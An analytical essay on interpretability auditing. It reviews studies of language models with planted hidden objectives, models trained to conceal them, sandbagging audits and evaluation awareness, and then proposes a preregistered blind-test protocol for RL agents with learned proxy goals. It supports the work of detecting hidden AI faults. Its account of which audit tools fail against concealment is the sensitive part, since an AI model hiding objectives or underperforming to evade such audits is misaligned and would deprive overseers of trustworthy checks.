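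For activation oracles and steering, a language model that didn't know the quirk read the tool's output and wrote a hypothesis, which a second model graded. Activation oracles averaged 41.1% accuracy on the directly trained models but only 16.3% on students distilled from them. In the most realistic of the seven methods, the researchers altered part of the data in the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. Accuracy on those models averaged 10.8%.

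No simple rule predicted which models would be hard to audit. The ranking of training methods often changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing unrelated material into the training data lowered activation oracles' accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that such mixing weakened the traces their method relied on. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so random variation between training runs doesn't seem to explain the differences.

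Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on models trained in several ways. The quirks they studied are trivial and the models are tiny, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger systems. But the results make it difficult to treat a tool's success rate on one model with a planted quirk as a property of the tool.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

The main objection to these audits is that planted faults leave clues that natural ones don't. In the 2025 game, the training data stated the hidden objective outright. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the objective easier to find in the data and the SAE features, and easier for the model to put into words. Anthropic adds that auditors can't expect a small part of the data to explain everything wrong with a real system.

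Karvonen and colleagues offer a more specific reason. Narrow training tends to make a concept active even when nothing in the conversation calls for it. An auditor can often find the planted quirk by checking the start of the model's reply for active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The natural behaviours in their study had ordinary causes in the prompt, such as a misleading name in a piece of code, so the related concepts were expected to be active and did not stand out. This could explain why activation-reading tools helped in some audits of planted faults but gave no benefit in their tests.

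The comparison is confounded because the task changed along with the type of fault. Auditors of planted models had to find a hidden behaviour, while the predictors in the study by Karvonen and colleagues already knew the behaviour and had to say whether an edit would change it. A tool might be good at drawing attention to an unknown behaviour but poor at predicting the effect of an edit. The lower scores for Szablewski and colleagues' more realistic models are better evidence, because the quirk and the task stayed the same.

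Researchers have also rarely checked how natural their models with planted objectives are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should show the intended behaviour reliably and remain about as capable as the original model. The paper also lists what earlier projects measured. For the model in the 2025 game, it lists only how often the model showed the target behaviour, not whether its activations still looked natural.

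Planted faults can also be harder to find, because researchers usually train the models to hide them. The low success rates on KTO-trained models in AuditBench show that this training can make most tools fail. A fault that arises by accident would normally not be hidden, unless the system is capable enough to conceal it without special training.

The objection is strongest against tools that rely on out-of-place concepts or compare the model with an earlier version, because both benefit directly from narrow training. It matters less for methods that only question the model, but those depend on the model's ability to describe itself. Either way, AuditBench's 35.5% and 58.0% can't be used to estimate how often an auditor would find a natural fault.

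Companies already use some of these tools on natural behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report, in their account of the replication, that methods from the 2025 game informed later audits of production models. Karvonen and colleagues discuss the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In both, Anthropic used interpretability on questions such as whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Nobody knows the correct answers to these questions, so the tools' answers can't be scored as in a blind audit, and most examples in the cards come with caveats about how far to trust them.

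## A blind test for agents whose proxy goal is unknown

Researchers can use small game-playing agents to score audits of faults that nobody planted. These agents pick up proxy goals through ordinary training, and researchers can find out what an agent pursues by watching it play thousands of altered levels. They could then record the answer, keep it secret, and give the agent to auditors.

Searches of preprints and the web up to October 2026 found no blind test in which auditors had to name a naturally learned proxy in a reinforcement-learning agent. Such a test may still exist, and a few published studies come close.

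### The nearest existing studies

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward. One agent was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

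| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description in words of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, probably because only that agent expected negative rewards. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When people were very confident in an answer based on the description of the next action, they were right 20.8% of the time. The video gave the best result in the study, but it mostly shows behaviour, so that result is weak evidence that looking inside a network helps.

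These agents pursued what their designers had rewarded, so there was no proxy goal to find. Participants also chose from a list. In a similar study, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), people selected up to two objects as the most important to each of three Pacman agents.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's preferred move, then trained agents to copy the expert. For the control agents, the added pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. They showed 31 students one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. With the maps, 67.7% said the other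 agent mainly used the hint pixels. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had planted the misleading cue themselves, and every student judged the same two agents.

The closest thing to an unprompted discovery comes from Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that turn the screen into named objects and relations, then choose a move with a decision tree that a person can read. One tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both their agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Importance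 maps had not revealed this reliance on the opponent, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

Delfosse and colleagues had no sealed answer key, so their success doesn't show how often the approach would miss a proxy. The approach also required them to build a special kind of agent, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives an ordinary network. And an agent that plays at random once the opponent disappears isn't competently pursuing another goal, so its fault may be more like an image classifier's reliance on a spurious cue than like the pursuit of the corner in the maze.

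Greydanus and colleagues had earlier used saliency maps to study a Pong agent. They reported that it attended to little besides its own paddle, and concluded that it had overfitted to its particular opponent. If their agent had learned the same shortcut, they were about half right. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists both statements among 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and records no experiment that tested either.

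### Proposals for auditing games and preregistration

*Auditing games for high-level interpretability* (Colognese, 2022) proposes a contest with three parties. A blue team claims to have an interpretability method, a red team designs a pass-or-fail test of it, and a judge checks that the blue team passes by using the method, not a giveaway. In one example, the red team trains several maze agents to reach different objects, and the blue team has to work out which object a given agent is trying to reach. In another, it trains one chess model to capture the king and a second to capture the queen. As in the Ms. Pacman study, the reward determines the right answer.

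Later games have mostly used planted faults. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), a red team trained two similar models, one on data containing a hidden harmful behaviour, and a blue team had to identify the harmful one. Methods based on adversarial attacks always succeeded on image classifiers when the red team gave hints. Effective audits of language models also needed hints.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, describes the limits of such games. It used ten models and one blue team, which couldn't repeat the game blind, so the results can't show how often a method would detect sandbagging. Several methods looked promising only in later analysis, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, and they don't consider this strong evidence that the methods would have worked blind.

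Other researchers want interpretability to adopt preregistration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to psychology's reforms after its replication crisis, including registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the results exist. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recommends above all that researchers state specific, falsifiable hypotheses. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, then check it blind on models they haven't studied.

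Researchers have a little practical experience with preregistration. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical pass marks before its analysis so that no one could quietly weaken a claim that failed. It credits three of its most useful results to failures that the pass marks made obvious. For *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine-learning researchers tried a preregistration template on a prediction exercise. Without it, several of them might have produced biased estimates of their models' accuracy.

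### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal that combines these ideas, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. **Choose the coincidences.** A team of builders writes a program that generates maze and platform levels and draws coincidences at random from a long list. In a maze, the reward might always lie in one region, in a dead end or beside a certain floor pattern. In a platform game, it might always lie on the highest ledge or just past an enemy. Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, with their differently sized cheese regions, are a small precedent.
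2. **Train a surplus of agents.** The builders train many agents for each coincidence with different random seeds. In some training runs, a small share of levels breaks the coincidence, which should lead more agents to learn the intended goal.
3. **Find out what each agent pursues.** The builders watch every agent under many distribution shifts. They keep 20 agents with a clear proxy and 20 clean controls that pursue the intended goal under all the shifts.
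4. **Seal the answers.** The key describes each agent's goal and records its behaviour on a set of unseen levels. The builders publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone can later check that nobody has changed it.
5. **Register the analysis.** Before the audit, the organizers publish the scoring rule, the pass mark and the comparisons they will make.
6. **Hand over the agents.** Someone who takes no part in the audit removes clues such as file names. Auditors then receive each agent's weights, its training levels and a description of the intended goal.
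7. **Collect the answers in stages.** For each agent, auditors first write down the goal they think it pursues and the probability that it has a proxy at all. They then see eight possible proxies and choose the likeliest, even if they think the agent has none. Finally, they see the unseen levels and predict what the agent will do. They can't revise earlier answers.
8. **Score the answers.** A judge who doesn't know which tools an auditor had compares the written answers with the key.

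The order in step 7 prevents auditors from getting hints from the eight options or the unseen levels before they write their answers. The written answer is the real test of whether auditors can name a proxy, but the multiple-choice answer is easier to analyse statistically.

The clean controls should come from the same kinds of training run as the faulty agents. If builders trained the controls on levels without any coincidence, auditors could identify them by examining the training levels instead of the network.

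A blind test seems feasible, at least for some proxies. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. If a test paired an agent that chose the line with one that chose the gem, nobody could use the training description alone to tell which was which.

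Training would also take fairly little compute. Each run in the simplified maze took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 200 agents would take about 133 hours. A run in the original maze took about 40 hours, so 200 agents would take about 8,000 hours.

### What the comparison groups decide

The test needs at least three groups of auditors, with chance deciding who joins which.

| Group | Training description | Behaviour on levels the auditors design | Weights and activations |
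|---|---|---|---|
| Description group | Yes | No | No |
| Behaviour group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network group | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The description group reads about the game, the reward and the training levels, but never sees the agent. The behaviour group also gets a level editor and a server that returns recordings of the agent playing the levels they submit. The network group has the agent's weights, so it can also run the agent on any level.

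Suppose the network group names 12 of the 20 proxies. If the description group names 11, nearly all of the network group's success could have come from guessing. Someone who reads that the reward always lay on the highest ledge may well guess that the agent seeks high ledges. That guess is useful, and a designer should probably make it before paying for an audit, but it requires no interpretability. The public predictions about the maze agent show how good such guesses can be.

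If the description group names 3 proxy goals and the behaviour group names 11, auditors needed to observe the agent's behaviour but probably didn't need to see inside it. Only the network group's improvement over the behaviour group can be credited to interpretability.

The groups also need equal time and computing power. Otherwise a network group that worked for 70 hours could beat a behaviour group that worked for 10 just by trying more levels. Zhong and colleagues similarly compare each internal tool with a "budget-matched" baseline that has the same record of the model's decisions.

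AI agents could do the auditing in all three groups, with many fresh runs in each, though human teams might do better. The target agents should vary in how hard they are to audit, since Anthropic reports that the white-box tools in AuditBench helped mainly with easier targets.

### Twenty agents and eight options

An auditor who picks one of eight options at random for each of the 20 agents with a proxy will get 2.5 right on average. The probability of getting at least six right is

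$$P(X\ge 6)=\sum_{k=6}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac18\right)^k\left(\tfrac78\right)^{20-k}\approx 0.031.$$

Six is therefore a reasonable pass mark for doing better than chance. Five would be too low, because a guesser gets five or more about 9.5% of the time. An auditor who can identify 40% of proxies would reach six about 87% of the time. But a test of this size could easily miss a more modest ability, since an auditor who can identify 30% would reach six only about 58% of the time.

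The calculation assumes the agents are independent. If five agents share a proxy, an auditor who works it out once gets five correct answers, and so does an auditor who makes one lucky guess and repeats it. The builders should also draw the proxies so that auditors can't rule out an option just because they have already used it.

But beating random guessing is a low standard. If the description group gets 40% right, an auditor who knows no more than that group should expect eight correct answers, rather than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The pass mark then rises from six to 13 for a similar level of confidence.

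Comparing the network group with the behaviour group takes even more agents. Suppose each group submits one answer for each of 20 agents, and the network group gets 12 right and the behaviour group eight. Both are right about six agents, which leaves eight that only one group gets right, six for the network group and two for the behaviour group. If the groups were equally good, the network group would still get at least six of those eight about 14% of the time, so its lead could easily be luck. With 40 agents and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 4%, and with 60 to about 1%. So 20 agents may be enough to show that auditors can do better than chance, but probably not that looking inside the network helped them.

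### What clean controls add

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) suggests that researchers ask how likely their method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent, and clean controls measure this directly.

Suppose an auditor, answering in writing, names the correct proxy for eight of the 20 agents that have one, names a wrong proxy for ten and reports no proxy for two. The auditor also reports a proxy in 18 of the 20 controls. The auditor has reported a proxy in 90% of both groups, so even though eight of the names are correct, a report of a proxy is no evidence that the agent has one.

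As with trojan detectors, false alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose ten of 100 agents have a proxy. At the same rates, the auditor would name the right proxy in four agents and the wrong one in five, and raise 81 false alarms among the rest, so only four of 90 reports would be correct. If the auditor had raised false alarms on just two of the 20 controls, the same rate would produce about nine false alarms here, and a developer would have about 18 reports to check instead of 90, with four of them correct.

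Twenty controls still give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even if an auditor raised no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the organizers would need 59 controls with no false alarms.

### Can the builders know the true proxy?

Colognese identified a basic problem with auditing games. To test a tool that detects some internal property, the red team needs models that it knows have the property, but it may need such a tool to find out which models do. Nobody could confidently write an answer key that had to include what a network internally represents as its goal.

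The key can instead describe behaviour, which is all the definition of goal misgeneralization requires. *CoinRun* uses the term "behavioural objective" for the reward an agent appears to maximize in both the training and new environments. The builders can measure this without examining the network's internals.

To measure each agent's preference in the colour and shape experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested it on 1,000 new levels and recorded which of two objects it reached first. They also found that an agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object along the way about 20% of the time, so an agent that reaches one object first in 80% of levels may have a complete preference for it. To separate a change of goal from a loss of skill, they recorded how many steps the agents took. A trained agent needed about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at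 random.

They also found a flaw in the original comparison. The software shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent's apparent preference for yellow could partly have been a preference for objects it could see. They redrew the objects and found that the agent still preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

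A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. The evidence suggests that agents that detected the yellow line through the green channel later preferred green lines, while those that used the red channel preferred yellow gems. A key that listed the goal as "likes yellow" would have been wrong for many agents, but it would have seemed right to anyone who tested only yellow gems against red lines.

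Builders also have to test every agent, not just a few from each type of training. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one stayed highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the builders included this agent in the test and assumed it was like the others, they could mark a correct answer wrong.

Even thorough testing can miss a proxy that nobody thought of. Before Delfosse and colleagues' discovery, a builder would probably have recorded a good Pong agent as following the ball. The protocol should therefore let auditors appeal before they see the key. An auditor could submit levels on which their description and its rivals predict different behaviour, and the builders could run the agent on them. If the auditor's description predicts the agent's behaviour better than the key does, the builders should accept it. Before the audit begins, the builders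 should also record any agent that no short description fits and leave it out of the main count.

### Auditors who recognize the game

Many interpretability researchers know the coin and cheese examples, as do language models trained on their papers. When shown a platform game with a coin at the right-hand end, either is likely to suggest "moves right" as the proxy goal before examining anything.

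Familiarity with a game can also mislead people about an agent's goal. In the Ms. Pacman study, when people saw a description of the agent's next action, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers and "eat energy pills and ghosts" in 59, although each goal was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suggest people may have preferred to believe that agents were trying to survive or eat dots.

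New artwork would help a little to keep auditors from relying on their memory of published cases, and choosing the training coincidences at random would help more. The builders could also include a few agents trained much like the published ones but with different goals. For example, an auditor relying on memory would misidentify the goal of an agent that had learned to seek the coin even though the coin was nearly always at the end of the level.

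The description group also guards against auditors recognizing a game from its description, since recognition would help both groups and so shouldn't create a gap between them. It doesn't guard against knowledge of a particular network's internals, which only the network group can use. For example, an auditor might remember that channel 55 tracks the cheese in a published maze agent. The builders should therefore train every network from scratch and keep the weights private until the audit ends.

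### Does designing a separating level count as interpretability?

An auditor in the network group might look at a few activations, give up on them, and find the proxy by moving objects around in the level editor. The judge in Colognese's game would disqualify this, because the game tests the blue team's method. But a strict ban on changing the environment would exclude a lot of good interpretability work. Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent to confirm what they had read in the decision tree, and the maze team built pairs of mazes to make its steering vectors.

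The comparison groups make settling the definition less important. The behaviour group can design levels too, so any benefit from designing them should appear in both groups' scores. If the network group still does better, access to the network helped, perhaps by suggesting which levels to try. The organizers could ask auditors to log each hypothesis when they first think of it, along with what prompted it. A hypothesis that came from a feature and then passed a test on a new level would count as a joint success.

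To test whether a network's internals can reveal a proxy goal without new levels, the organizers could add a fourth group of auditors, who would examine and edit activations through a server that accepts only training levels. This test would be much harder, because the auditors would have only the agent's internal computations and its responses to edits to tell the goals apart. They might do badly even if their tools were useful in ordinary work, where they could also move the coin.
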